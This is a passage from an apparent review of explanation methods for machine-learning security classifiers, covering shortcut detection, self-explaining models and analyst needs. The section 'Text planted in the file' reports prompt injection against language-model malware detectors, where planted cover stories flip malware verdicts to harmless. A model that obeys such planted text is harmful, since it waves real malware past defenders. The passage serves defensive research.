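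Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, call using explanations to find a classifier's errors "model verification" and distinguish it from helping analysts with alerts. Designers typically know machine learning and most analysts don't, so they need different explanations. Of the studies that Nadeem and colleagues reviewed, 58% supported model users and 22.3% supported model designers. Six, including the LEMNA paper, assumed that the same person designs and uses the model.

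### Shortcuts

Developers mostly look for shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the available data but have no lasting connection to whether an input is harmful. Warnecke and colleagues read the explanations for their four classifiers and report features unrelated to security in all four tasks.

Malicious PDFs often use JavaScript to run their attack, so the JavaScript counts that dominated malicious PDF verdicts are not strictly a shortcut. But JavaScript is so much more common in the malicious files that a rule using only `count_javascript` would be right about 91% of the time on equal numbers of malicious and benign files. Warnecke and colleagues consider this reliance on a few indicators unsatisfying, because an attacker could evade the classifier by avoiding JavaScript or disguising it. Other important features, such as the number of US-letter page boxes, have no obvious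 link to harm.

For the Android classifier Drebin+, the gradient had revealed a combination of touchscreen, launcher and internet features in one harmless app, and the same combination characterized several harmless apps. The explanations of malicious verdicts made more sense because they highlighted the permission to send text messages, which fits malware such as FakeInstaller that secretly texts premium-rate numbers. For DAMD, the bytecode classifier, the explanations highlighted the same instructions in every GoldDream sample, all from the method that intercepts incoming texts and calls.

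The explanations for VulDeePecker highlighted many semicolons, brackets and equals signs, which Warnecke and colleagues take as a sign that the network overfits its training data. They also warn against reading too much into tokens that look sensible. In the buffer-overflow example, the explanation highlighted `INT0` and `INT1`, the placeholders for the buffer sizes, 50 and 100. A programmer would take these tokens for the sizes themselves, but the network had no access to the numbers.

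### A bad explanation or a bad classifier

The explanation that highlights the semicolons may be wrong about what the network used, or it may correctly show that the network relies on punctuation. The first possibility is serious because Integrated Gradients had its worst deletion score on VulDeePecker. But a developer who dismisses every implausible explanation will also dismiss the ones that correctly reveal a defect.

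The easiest check is to count how often the feature occurs in each class. Integrated Gradients ranked `pos_page_avg`, a feature based on where pages appear in the file, among the top features for malicious PDFs, but it is present in 100% of both the malicious and the harmless files. Because the developers reduced every feature to 0 or 1, it is constant and cannot help separate the classes. The attribution may still be correct relative to its baseline, an all-zero file that lacks the feature, but the feature isn't a shortcut. However, counting single features can miss combinations. The touchscreen, launcher and internet features are each common in both classes, so a developer would have to count how often all three occur together and check what else the app contains.

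A more direct check is to change the feature in a valid input and query the classifier again. Nadeem and colleagues did this on CTU-13, a public dataset of normal traffic and traffic from machines infected with botnet malware. They trained a gradient boosting classifier and used SHAP to explain 140 of its verdicts. The explanations showed a strong reliance on the destination port, the source port and the connection's start time. They then took a harmless connection that the classifier had labelled malicious with a probability of 65% and moved its start time four weeks earlier. The classifier now labelled it harmless with a probability of 94%.

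The altered record is realistic because the same connection could have happened four weeks earlier. The test therefore confirms that the explanation was right about the start time and that the classifier had partly learned when the attacks took place. If the score had stayed the same, the developer would have needed to change the start time and any redundant features together before drawing a conclusion.

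Counting training examples can also explain a particular mistake. The classifier labeled one malicious connection harmless, and SHAP gave port 3389 as the main reason. Mostly harmless machines used this port in the training data, so the classifier had probably learned, wrongly, to treat it as a sign of harmless traffic. SHAP's explanation was therefore probably faithful, even though it looks like an error because the port belongs to Windows remote desktop, a common target of attacks.

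Retraining without the suspicious features shows how much the classifier's performance depended on them. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, fell from 86.4% to 74.4% without the start time and source port. For a single decision tree, it fell from 83.6% to 58.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Nadeem and colleagues call this an improvement, because the old scores made the models look better than they were. That is reasonable, but a lower score on the same dataset doesn't show that the new model works better elsewhere. Even a small drop wouldn't have shown that the original classifier ignored these features, because a retrained model can use others instead, as happened in Tolay's retraining test.

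### How TRUSTEE extracts a decision tree

Checking for shortcuts one verdict at a time is slow. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, introduced TRUSTEE, which summarizes a whole classifier as one small decision tree. It works as follows:

1. Label the training data with the classifier's own verdicts instead of the true labels.
2. Draw a random sample, train a decision tree on part of it and test the tree on the rest.
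3. Add the inputs on which the tree and the classifier disagree to the data again, with the classifier's verdicts, so that later trees see them more often.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times and keep the tree that best matches the classifier.
5. Prune that tree to the k branches that handle the most inputs.
6. Repeat the whole process several times and return the tree that agrees most often with the others.

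The last step reduces the chance that one unlucky sample determines the result. A developer then reads the top of the tree. If one or two features are enough to sort most of the data, the classifier may have learned a shortcut, or the problem may just be easy. Jacobs and colleagues stress that one confirmed shortcut shows that a classifier is untrustworthy, but finding none doesn't show that it is sound.

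The tree is still a surrogate, and *How do I fool you?* (2019) points out that even a surrogate that agrees perfectly with the classifier may use different features. A suspicious feature at the top of the tree therefore needs the same checks as any other.

### Do malware classifiers detect packing?

Packing compresses or encrypts a program's contents, which the program restores when it runs. Software companies use it to protect their code, and malware authors use it to hide theirs. Because malware is packed more often, a classifier might learn to detect packing instead of harm. In *Beyond the Wrapper* (May 2026), Mohammed and Zhang used TRUSTEE to investigate whether classifiers of Windows programs do this.

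They trained five TabNet models, which are deep networks for feature tables, on each of six mixtures of files. Each mixture contained 4,396 packed malicious programs and about as many harmless ones. The share of harmless programs that were packed rose from 0% in the first mixture to 100% in the last, in steps of 20 points. They then extracted a tree from each network and located the top features in the files.

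In the first mixture, the top feature in four of the five runs was the string `QQSV`. It occurred in 3,018 of the harmless programs and in 339 to 373 of the malicious ones, depending on the run. A text viewer shows these letters for four machine instructions that save values to memory. The compiler produces this pattern, which has nothing to do with any harm the program does. Packing scrambles the code and usually removes the pattern.

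When the mixture included packed harmless programs, byte sequences from digital signature certificates usually became the top feature. In the third mixture, one such sequence occurred in 67% of the packed harmless programs, 61% of the unpacked harmless ones and 4% of the malware. Certificate sequences still ranked first when every program was packed, so packing could not separate the classes. Overall, Mohammed and Zhang judged that 85% to 90% of the top features did not reflect malicious behavior.

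The results suggest that the networks learned whatever distinguished the two collections, and that packing was the distinguishing feature in only some mixtures. Whether a certificate counts as a shortcut is debatable, since a valid signature from a known company is some evidence that a program is safe. But the feature records only that certain bytes are present. A malware author could probably append those bytes to a file without having a valid signature. Appending them would also be a good test of whether the network relies on them.

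None of the mixtures contained unpacked malware, so the study can't show whether the networks would miss it. Mohammed and Zhang report that XGBoost relied on the same kinds of features as TabNet. But for the first mixture, the top features and importance scores they list for the two models are identical in all five runs, to three decimal places. Two separately trained models would be very unlikely to match this closely, so this is probably a copying error.

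Mohammed and Zhang repeated the analysis with XGBoost on another dataset, EMBER. One tree depended entirely on a measure of randomness in the file's bytes, another entirely on whether the program imports a particular Windows function, and a third mostly on web addresses. They conclude that the classifier depends on one feature at a time. But the main feature changed completely between runs, so it is at least as likely that the trees are poor copies of the classifier.

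### Time-to-live: a shortcut in network traffic

Every internet packet carries a time-to-live value, which each router lowers by one. The value on arrival depends on the sender's settings and the number of routers the packet passed through, so it gives some information about where the packet came from but little about its purpose. In one intrusion dataset, Shreekumar and colleagues found that most harmless connections had a minimum time-to-live of 31, while attacks often had higher values, such as 254.

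Their classifier, XSEC, which explains each of its verdicts, ranked this value among its top three features for both a harmless connection with a value of 31 and an attack with 254. Shreekumar and colleagues present this as a success because the explanations match a real pattern in the data, though they note that the pattern is specific to this dataset. XSEC also misclassified an attack with a value of 31 as harmless and a harmless connection with 254 as an attack. The explanations may well be faithful, but they show that XSEC relies on this value as a shortcut.

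LIME and SHAP ranked the value lower, between 8th and 31st, for the two correctly classified connections. They were explaining a different network, which may have relied less on that value, so the lower ranks don't mean LIME and SHAP are less accurate.

*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) shows the harm such a shortcut can do. The study trained four classifiers, two of them deep networks, to detect password-guessing attacks on a web server. The training traffic came from a university campus and the test traffic from machines hosted by several cloud companies. After each round, the researchers used TRUSTEE to look for shortcuts, then collected new training data to remove them.

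| Round | Feature at the top of the tree | F1 on campus training data | F1 on cloud traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | Time-to-live | 1.00 | 0.56–0.66 |
| More varied machines | Size of the server's initial TCP window | 0.97–1.00 | 0.61–0.78 |
| Slower attacks, more varied harmless traffic | Average size of packet segments | 0.88–0.97 | 0.92–0.95 |

The first shortcut arose because almost all the machines that generated harmless traffic had the same time-to-live value. The classifiers therefore treated connections with other values as attacks, and most of their errors on cloud traffic were false alarms. LIME and SHAP ranked time-to-live first in all 100 cases the researchers examined. *In Search of netUnicorn* does not treat this ranking alone as enough to prove a shortcut, but the campus network's layout and the cloud results supported that conclusion.

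Removing the suspicious feature worked less well than collecting better data. Classifiers trained on the original data without time-to-live scored between 0.55 and 0.87 on cloud traffic, and those trained on the second dataset without the window size scored between 0.58 and 0.91. Some of the third dataset's advantage may come from its larger amount of harmless traffic rather than the removal of shortcuts.

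### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In these cases, someone recognized the suspicious feature after seeing it in an explanation. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether people can do this without knowing what to look for (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). They trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a classifier had learned the shortcut, they added the tag, pattern or blur to clean images and checked that the classifier switched its prediction to the associated class for more than 85% of them.

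Attributions could reveal the tag and the stripes when the researchers already knew about them and explained images that contained them. They were less effective for the blur, and sometimes made a sound classifier appear to rely on a shortcut. In a study with 200 participants, none of the three kinds of explanation helped people who had not been told about possible shortcuts, and only one kind helped those who had. That kind measures how much a classifier depends on a concept the user specifies, so the user has to suspect the concept already.

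*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations from models with and without the shortcut, but developers seldom have a clean model for comparison.

The image results may be too pessimistic for feature tables, where a name like `StartTime` near the top of a list is hard to overlook. They are probably more relevant to raw code and byte sequences, since no one could interpret `QQSV` until it was found in the files. Testing on data from a different source can reveal a problem even if no one suspects a particular feature. In the campus experiment, the fall in F1 from 1.00 to about 0.6 was enough to reveal a problem, and the explanations then helped the researchers identify it.

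## Classifiers that explain themselves, and other alternatives

A developer can test an explanation by retraining the classifier or searching the training data. An analyst with a queue of alerts usually can't do either, and might be better served by a classifier that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions call for models of this kind, and that explaining black boxes instead is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could do catastrophic harm. Rudin's examples come from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision. Applied to security, the argument needs four premises:

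1. Wrong verdicts can do serious harm, so people need to know how a classifier reaches them.
2. A post-hoc explanation can differ from what the classifier did, and the reader usually can't tell when it does.
3. Such explanations encourage people to keep a classifier that they ought to replace.
4. A model that people can read directly would do the job about as well.

Security teams can easily accept that wrong verdicts do harm, and the evidence on fidelity, stability and manipulation supports the claim that explanations often mislead without warning. The claim that explanations keep bad classifiers in use has less support. In the netUnicorn experiment, explanations had the opposite effect because they showed the researchers which shortcuts to remove.

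Transplanting the five features that LEMNA ranked highest flipped the label of 75% of PDFs, which would be unlikely if explanations matched a classifier's reasoning only by chance. For security classifiers, then, some critics go too far when they argue that any such match is a matter of chance and that explanations of black boxes are mere rationalisations. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) summarises their case before answering it.

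*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies to Rudin that an explanation of one verdict can reveal patterns that an account of the whole model misses. It also argues that human experts' explanations are unreliable too, yet people check them instead of giving them up. This is a good reply for developers, who can do the checking, but it helps an auditor much less if the company under audit supplies the explanations. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that such a company can pick whichever of many possible explanations suits it, without anyone noticing. It adds that an auditor who can test the explanations would usually do better to test the decisions themselves.

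### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

The most disputed premise is that deep models are more accurate than simpler ones. Bhusal and colleagues write that complex deep models often do outperform simpler ones on raw data such as system logs, and that monitoring systems increasingly rely on them for this reason. Their log experiment doesn't test this claim, because they trained only DeepLog (F1 score 94.32%) and no simpler model for comparison.

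Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026) ran a more direct test in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*. They used standard tools to extract facts from Windows programs, such as which sensitive functions a program imports and which known capabilities its code matches. They then trained a logistic regression, which adds a fixed amount to the score for each fact. It detected 88.24% of the malware in the test set and wrongly flagged 1.91% of harmless files. Their proposed detector, S1Mal, which uses a language model with eight billion parameters, detected 93.47% and wrongly flagged 1.45%.

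The logistic regression therefore missed nearly twice as much malware, which many security teams would not accept. But on malware from another source and an earlier period, it detected 66.46%, compared with 54.75% for S1Mal. Some of that lead comes from its more lenient threshold, but it also ranked malicious files above harmless ones slightly more reliably (0.9501 against 0.9453, where 1 is perfect).

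This only partly answers the point about raw data, because a decompiler and a library of expert-written rules had already turned the raw programs into facts. A readable model may need people to do by hand what a deep network learns on its own. Its weights can also easily mislead an engineer, because the way weight is split between two facts that always occur together is arbitrary, as it was for the paired JavaScript markers.

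### XSEC: masks and prototypes

XSEC, the classifier that Shreekumar and colleagues designed for security data, is a compromise between a readable model and a deep network. It contains neural networks, but it classifies each input by comparing parts of it with learned examples, called prototypes, and builds its explanation from the same comparisons. Each class has ten prototypes.

Every prototype has its own mask, a list of ones and zeros that selects a few features and ignores the rest. XSEC multiplies the input by the mask, and an encoder network turns the result into a point in an abstract space. It then measures the distance dⱼ from that point to prototype j and converts it into a similarity score:

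sⱼ = log( (dⱼ² + 1) / (dⱼ² + ε) )

where ε is a constant between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.01, a perfect match scores 4.6, a distance of 1 scores 0.7 and a distance of 3 scores 0.1. A final layer computes the class probabilities from the similarity scores and nothing else.

For the explanation, XSEC takes the prototypes of the predicted class that match best and adds up their masks, each multiplied by its similarity score:

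w = Σ sⱼ · mⱼ, over the n best matches

Suppose a PDF closely matches two malicious prototypes, with scores of 4.6 and 0.7. The mask of the better match selects `count_js` and `count_action`, and the other mask selects `count_js` and `count_font`. The explanation gives `count_js` a weight of 5.3 (4.6 + 0.7), `count_action` 4.6 and `count_font` 0.7. In the experiments, using the three best matches generally gave the best explanations.

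The masks are learned along with the rest of the model, so the training objective includes penalties that push their values towards 0 or 1, keep the number of selected features small and make the masks differ from one another. When Shreekumar and colleagues removed the last of these penalties, XSEC learned masks on the phishing data that selected no features, so every explanation consisted of zeros.

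One advantage of XSEC is that a feature no mask selects cannot affect the verdict, whereas a low-ranked feature in a LIME explanation still might. XSEC explanations can also include a feature's absence as evidence, which Integrated Gradients cannot do with a baseline of zeros. For example, the explanation for one harmless connection included its TCP flags being 0.

The table compares XSEC's accuracy with that of the most accurate conventional or competing network on each dataset.

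| Input | XSEC | Strongest other network | XSEC's errors per 1,000 | Other network's errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF files | 98.95% | 99.85% | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| Phishing websites | 93.85% | 96.45% | 61.5 | 35.5 |
| Network intrusion | 99.15% | 99.47% | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| Windows malware families | 94.79% | 96.56% | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| Network attack types | 99.92% | 100.00% | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Shreekumar and colleagues describe the loss as small, which is true in percentage points, but XSEC wrongly flags 0.70% of harmless PDFs, seven times the rate of an ordinary multilayer perceptron (0.10%). At a gateway that scans 100,000 harmless PDFs a day, that would mean 700 false alarms instead of 100.

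Part of this loss comes from the choice to use ten prototypes per class. With 20, accuracy rose to 99.70% on PDFs and 95.30% on phishing sites, but the explanations got worse, slightly for PDFs and badly for the two network datasets. Prototypes alone don't seem to cause the loss, since ProtoPNet, a prototype network from image research, was the most accurate network on the last three datasets in the table. But ProtoPNet has no masks over features, so Shreekumar and colleagues had to use gradients to find which features influenced its predictions.

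### Whether XSEC's explanations are more faithful

Shreekumar and colleagues ran keep, transplant and deletion tests like those in the LEMNA paper. XSEC did best in the keep test on PDFs and both network datasets. In the transplant test, it did best on network intrusion and was competitive elsewhere. In the deletion test, which randomized the top features, occlusion did best and XSEC was comparable to the other methods. XSEC consistently beat LIME, SHAP, plain gradients, ProtoPNet and a transformer whose attention weights served as the explanation, but not Integrated Gradients, which requires no new kind of classifier.

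The results suggest that XSEC finds features sufficient for a verdict more reliably than features necessary for it. This would fit XSEC's design, in which an explanation uses three of the ten prototypes for the predicted class. The other seven may keep the verdict unchanged when the features in the explanation are randomized.

An XSEC explanation also describes the calculation less exactly than it seems to. The verdict depends on all the prototypes, including those of the other class, and on the final layer's weights, which the explanation formula leaves out. The classifier can label a file malicious partly because the file resembles no harmless prototype, and the explanation would not show this. Training discourages such verdicts but doesn't rule them out.

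The encoder is still a neural network, so nobody can read how it combines the features that a mask selects. If a mask selects both JavaScript markers, the encoder might need both or only one, and the explanation gives them equal weight either way. Like SHAP, it therefore fails to distinguish the two toy detectors. Similarity scores are always positive, so no feature can count against a verdict.

XSEC uses the same masks, fixed in training, for every input. Each explanation uses three of the ten prototypes for a class, so malicious files have only 120 possible combinations of masks. If every mask value is exactly 0 or 1, three masks can produce at most seven different nonzero weights, so any list of ten features must contain ties. This coarseness makes the explanations concise and repeatable, but two malicious files that match the same three prototypes get the same list of features, even if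 quite different contents produced the match.

XSEC's perfect repeatability applies to a single trained model. A retrained XSEC would learn new masks, and Shreekumar and colleagues did not measure how much its explanations would change. They tested an attack on phishing data that changes the explanation but keeps the label. Under this attack, XSEC's explanations had a similarity of 0.754 to the originals, compared with 0.131 for LIME's. The gap overstates XSEC's advantage because LIME's explanations vary between runs even without an attack. The researchers also say the result does not establish robustness against attackers who adapt to XSEC.

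All five datasets are tables of 38 to 135 features. When the number of features for Windows malware was raised from 100 to 500, accuracy rose from 94.79% to 96.36% but fidelity fell, and Shreekumar and colleagues recommend reducing the number of features before training. XSEC is a reasonable option for a PDF or network classifier whose owner can tolerate more errors, but these results don't show that a self-explaining classifier can replace deep models on raw logs or bytecode.

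### DeepAID: the nearest normal example

An anomaly detector such as DeepLog is trained only on normal data, so it does not learn what attacks look like. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) therefore argue in *DeepAID* that an explanation should show why the detector did not accept an input as normal, rather than why it classified the input as an attack. Their method searches for a similar input that the detector does accept, called the reference, and reports the difference between the two.

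For a table of features, the search solves

minimize ‖x* − x‖₂ + λ · ‖x* − x‖₀, subject to E(x*) < t

where x is the anomaly and x* the reference. The first term is the distance between them, and the second counts the features that differ. E is the detector's error when it tries to reconstruct its input, which is large for unusual inputs, and t is the error at which it raises an alarm. DeepAID adjusts the features in small steps until the error falls just below t, keeps the most influential change, restores the other features and repeats.

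Unlike Integrated Gradients and SHAP, this approach distinguishes between the two toy detectors. If either JavaScript marker is enough for detection, the nearest harmless file has neither. If the detector needs both, the nearest harmless file lacks only one. An analyst could compare the original file with the harmless one to see which changes would alter the verdict.

With logs, DeepAID has to determine whether the problem is the latest event or the events before it. It replaces the latest event if changing the earlier events would hardly make it more likely and the network predicted some other event with reasonable confidence. Otherwise, it changes the earlier events. In the log window that Bhusal and colleagues examined, it replaced the latest event, event 9, with event 1. This shows the analyst that DeepLog predicted the block of data would pass its check, but an error occurred instead.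 In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the problem was at the start of the sequence, and DeepAID replaced an update of the system's block map with a notice that a block was arriving.

The differences can also expose faults in the detector's input. For one false alarm, DeepAID reported that a correlation coefficient of about 10²⁸ should have been about 1. Since no correlation can exceed 1, an expert could tell that the program computing the features probably had a bug.

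Han and colleagues measured fidelity by how often the detector accepted anomalies as normal after they applied the reported changes. With 10% of the features, DeepAID beat the other methods by more than 50%. But the test favors DeepAID because DeepAID searches for changes that make the detector accept the input. Deletion tests favor occlusion through the same circularity. LIME, LEMNA and DeepLIFT were at a further disadvantage because they could not explain the anomaly detector itself, so Han and colleagues trained a substitute classifier for them to explain.

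The circularity matters less if the analyst only needs to know that the detector would accept this altered input, which is all the method guarantees and which one query can confirm. The reported features may not be the only ones that mattered, since a different reference might be almost as close. For tabular data, the search also keeps each feature within its valid range but does not enforce relations between features, so a reference could have an average packet length greater than its maximum packet length.

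### Explanations with a proof

A formal explanation is a set of features that provably fixes the verdict. For a classifier F and an input x, the set S must satisfy

for every input x′: if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then F(x′) = F(x)

Changing the features outside the set cannot change the verdict. The set must also be minimal, so that removing any feature from it breaks this guarantee. For the toy detector that needs both markers, the only such set is {`count_js`, `count_javascript`}. If either marker is enough, there are two such sets, {`count_js`} and {`count_javascript`}, and a tool that reports only one does not show that the other exists.

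A common way to find a set of features that guarantees the verdict is to start with all the features and try to drop them one by one. For each feature, a logic solver searches for a counterexample, an input that matches the original on the remaining features but gets a different verdict. If the solver proves that none exists, the feature can be dropped.

Jemaa, Rashid and Tahar (2025), in *Extending XReason*, applied formal explanations to an intrusion detector with 18 features. The detector was a LightGBM model, which is a set of decision trees similar to XGBoost. The method turns each test in a tree, such as "is this feature above 0.5?", into a true-or-false variable for the solver. They compared the formal explanations with rankings from SHAP and LIME. The average Spearman correlation was 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones.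 Correlations for individual explanations ranged from −0.28 to 0.59 for SHAP and from −0.70 to 0.72 for LIME.

Jemaa and colleagues treat these figures as evidence that SHAP and LIME are less correct. The comparison is too harsh, because a formal explanation only separates features into those in the set and those outside it. Even a method that ranked every feature in the set above every other feature could not reach a correlation of 1. With 18 features, the highest possible value is about 0.87 if the set contains nine of them and 0.65 if it contains three. The averages are still far below that. However, SHAP may have given high ranks to features from another set that also guarantees the verdict, or it may have correctly measured average contributions, which are a different quantity. The result shows that an analyst should not read the top of a SHAP or LIME list as a set of features that guarantees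 the verdict.

The guarantee also covers every combination of feature values, including impossible ones. If real PDFs always contained both JavaScript markers or neither, one marker would determine the verdict on any real file, but the formal explanation for the detector that needs both would still list both. For some inputs, even a minimal explanation could include most of the features.

The main obstacle is computation, because each attempt to drop a feature requires a proof about all possible inputs. A PDF with 135 features would need 135 proofs. For ReLU networks, finding such a proof is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Jemaa and colleagues report no running times, and their detector was a set of trees with few features. Their results make formal explanations look promising for small tree models, but it remains unclear whether such explanations are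 practical for deep security classifiers.

### Written explanations from language models

Analysts may find a paragraph of text easier to use than a list of features. Karbab (2026), in *AsmRAG*, describes a malware detector that writes one. It disassembles a program into functions, removes standard library code and uses a language model to turn each remaining function into a vector of 4,096 numbers. For each function, it then retrieves the most similar functions from a collection of known malware and harmless software and computes

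α = Σ similarity to malicious neighbors / Σ similarity to all neighbors

If four malicious neighbors each have a similarity of 0.9 and one harmless neighbor has 0.8, α is 3.6/4.4, or 0.82. AsmRAG flags functions with an α above 0.70, and it calls a program malicious if it flags more than 15% of the program's functions. AsmRAG achieved an F1 score of 96.0%, compared with 93.0% for a standard tree-based detector.

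A second language model writes the explanation only after this vote. It receives one flagged function and its closest match in the malware collection, and describes what the two have in common. For example, for a heavily disguised sample from the Ramnit family, it wrote that both functions search memory for a Windows library and find the routines they need by comparing hashes of the routines' names.

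Karbab split 500 of these explanations into 2,148 claims and had another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, check each one against the code. It rated 91.1% as supported, 6.3% as partly supported and 2.6% as unsupported. A reverse engineer with 11 years' experience rechecked 200 claims and disagreed with 19 of the ratings, mostly over what counts as partly supported. Karbab also compared explanations of other programs with their original source code and found that 11 of 527 checkable claims, or 2.1%, were invented.

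| Type of claim | Number | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, such as constants and loops | 1,084 | 97.1% | 0.5% |
| Structural, such as patterns of system calls | 617 | 90.8% | 2.0% |
| Behavioral, such as the function's role in an attack | 447 | 81.6% | 7.3% |

The errors are concentrated in the claims an analyst is most likely to act on. Even so, factual accuracy is good, and the check against source code makes it unlikely that a lenient judge inflated the results.

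They do not measure fidelity, however. A claim counts as supported if it is true of the code, even if it had nothing to do with the verdict. The verdict came from the similarity of vectors, and the model that writes the text has no access to why two vectors are close. The text also covers only one function. AsmRAG flags a program with 100 functions only if more than 15 look malicious, so removing the one in the explanation would often leave the verdict unchanged. The list of retrieved functions and their votes explains the verdict more faithfully than the text does, though it is much less pleasant to read.

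Karbab notes that computing the vectors for a program with 1,000 functions takes substantial GPU resources, and recommends AsmRAG for files that a faster detector has already flagged.

### Text planted in the file

A language model that reads a suspicious program also reads text that the attacker wrote. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that a false cover story in a part of the program that never runs could sway the verdicts of leading language models. A defensive prompt reduced the number of malicious files judged harmless by only about half.

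Answers to narrow questions might be harder to sway than an overall verdict. Basciano and colleagues tested this with CLM-8B, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer to a question instead of writing text. They asked it whether a program was malware, and separately asked 32 narrow questions, such as whether the program writes code into another running process and makes it run that code. They then added false claims and instructions to the description of each file. This shifted 70.50% of the malware verdicts towards harmless, but only 11.05% of the narrow answers. The difference makes sense, because a claim that a file is safe doesn't directly answer a question about what its code does.

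The narrow answers did not make the detector robust, though. The table shows how much malware each of four detectors caught at a threshold set to flag about 1% of harmless files.

| Basis of the decision | No planted text | Planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Single verdict question | 6.50% | 0.00% |
| 32 narrow answers, combined by decision trees | 59.50% | 1.50% |
| CLM-8B's internal representation of the file | 88.00% | 72.00% |
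| Narrow answers and representation together (S1Mal) | 89.50% | 52.00% |

The detector that used only the narrow answers failed almost completely because many small shifts in the same direction add up. If a detector summed the evidence and each of 32 answers moved the log-odds by 0.1 towards harmless, a 0.90 probability that a file is malicious would drop to 0.27. The detector based on the internal representation withstood the planted text best, but it flagged 23.26% of harmless files that contained such text.

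Basciano and colleagues tried to defend the detectors by adding a line of warning to the description whenever a filter found text addressed to an analyst, but detection fell further, to 33.00% for the internal representation and 28.00% for S1Mal. On the development data, the filter had flagged 16.67% of harmless files and only 2.00% of malware, so the detectors treated the warning as a sign that a file was harmless. The researchers suggest showing the warning to the analyst and keeping it out of the model's input.

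Basciano and colleagues present the 32 answers as the behaviors behind each of S1Mal's decisions. The answers are mostly accurate about the file. When asked about items that were not in the file, CLM-8B wrongly confirmed 10.63% of those drawn at random and about 1% of common or closely related ones. But on the full test set, the answers alone detected 57.90% of malware and the internal representation alone detected 90.90%, at similar rates of false alarms. Much of S1Mal's performance must therefore come from the representation, which nobody can read. An analyst who sees that a program "injects code into another process" may be reading a true statement that contributed little to the alert.

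## What analysts need, and what explanations cost

Even a faithful explanation helps an analyst only if the analyst has time to read it, can understand it and can act on it. Bhusal and colleagues interviewed four security experts about this, one specializing in logs, one in malware and two in altered images.

The log specialist had over ten years' experience and knew the dataset, but had never worked with explanation methods and needed help with the colors in the DeepLog tables. Because the methods ranked different events as most important, the specialist wanted a measure of confidence for each ranking. Attribution methods don't normally provide one. For LIME or SHAP, the overlap between repeated runs could be a rough substitute, but this wouldn't work for Integrated Gradients, which gives the same result on every run.

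The malware specialist would discard any method that didn't rank image positions first, leaving only Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. This would exclude GradientShap, even though it was more faithful than DeepLIFT in Bhusal and colleagues' own correlation test. But the specialist was intrigued that SHAP had picked `author_dot`, having never thought of dots in the author field as a sign of malware, and asked for an explanation in words and example files in which the feature had helped.

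The two image experts compared heat maps for an ordinary picture of a bird and an altered copy. One saw little difference between the maps. The other thought the highlighted pixels were concentrated in the first and scattered in the second. Both criticized the maps, and one said such explanations "need to be validated" before anyone bases a decision on them.

Bhusal and colleagues summarized the interviews in three ratings. Coherence measures how well an explanation fits what the user already knows, and actionability measures how much it can guide a decision. The third rating measures how much expertise a reader needs, from 1 (hardly any) to 5.

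| Task | Expertise needed | Coherence | Actionability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | 2 | low | low |
| PDF malware | 2 | medium | low to medium |
| Altered images | 1 to 2 | low | low |

Coherence is a form of plausibility, so a low rating may mean that the explanation is wrong, that the classifier relies on something odd, or that the expert's expectation is mistaken. The low actionability ratings are more worrying. To the researchers' surprise, the experts could read the explanations after a short introduction, but they still didn't know what to do with them.

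Four interviews are weak evidence, however. Even if four experts drawn at random from the profession had all agreed on something, the share of the profession that agrees could be as low as 47% at the 95% confidence level. These four were not a random sample, only one covered logs and only one covered PDFs, and the two who looked at the same images disagreed about what they saw. Bhusal and colleagues' conclusion that current methods don't meet the needs of security users may well be right, but it needs support from larger studies.

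### What practitioners ask for

For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 security practitioners for about an hour each. They asked about machine learning tools, older tools that apply hand-written rules, and explanations. Seven participants were managers and only two were security analysts, so the results describe the views of people who buy, build and run these tools more than the views of those who work through the alerts.

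Most study participants were more concerned about whether a tool classifies correctly than about whether it explains its decisions, although researchers often assume that the lack of explanations is what keeps machine learning out of security operations. False alarms bothered participants most, and they would drop a tool that raised too many. They were more forgiving of missed attacks, because every tool misses some and another tool might catch them.

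Thirteen participants did find machine-learning tools hard to use. One manager compared their output to a car's "check engine light", which shows that something is wrong but not what. Rules were not always better, because when a complicated rule written by someone else raises an alarm, the same manager's team looks for its author to ask what it means. So a readable model can still puzzle its users, which weakens the case for replacing deep classifiers for readability alone.

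To find out what kind of explanation would help, Mink and colleagues described four:

- the features that mattered most to the verdict
- the classifier's confidence
- similar files or events with known labels
- past events involving the same file or address

Participants thought that highlighted features could help them understand a model and check that it was working correctly. They also wanted to understand the attack and decide how to respond, which required context, such as how an event connects to earlier ones. Some worried that explanations would overload or mislead analysts. One researcher said that a verdict with 72% confidence makes security people nervous because they want a definite answer.

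Only four of the 18 named resistance to attack as an important factor in choosing a tool. If buyers of explanation tools have the same priorities, suppliers have little commercial reason to defend explanations against manipulation.

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centers and interviewed 21 from seven centers, mostly in the UK. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and two disagreed. Fifteen said they often have to judge whether an automated alert is accurate, and nobody disagreed. Eighteen thought that a person must take part in detection and first analysis.

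The interviews showed that "false positive" covers both false alarms, which have no security event behind them, and benign triggers, which are correct alarms about something the organization has decided to accept. For example, a tool may correctly report an outdated version of Java on a machine that needs it to run an old program. Practitioners attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers.

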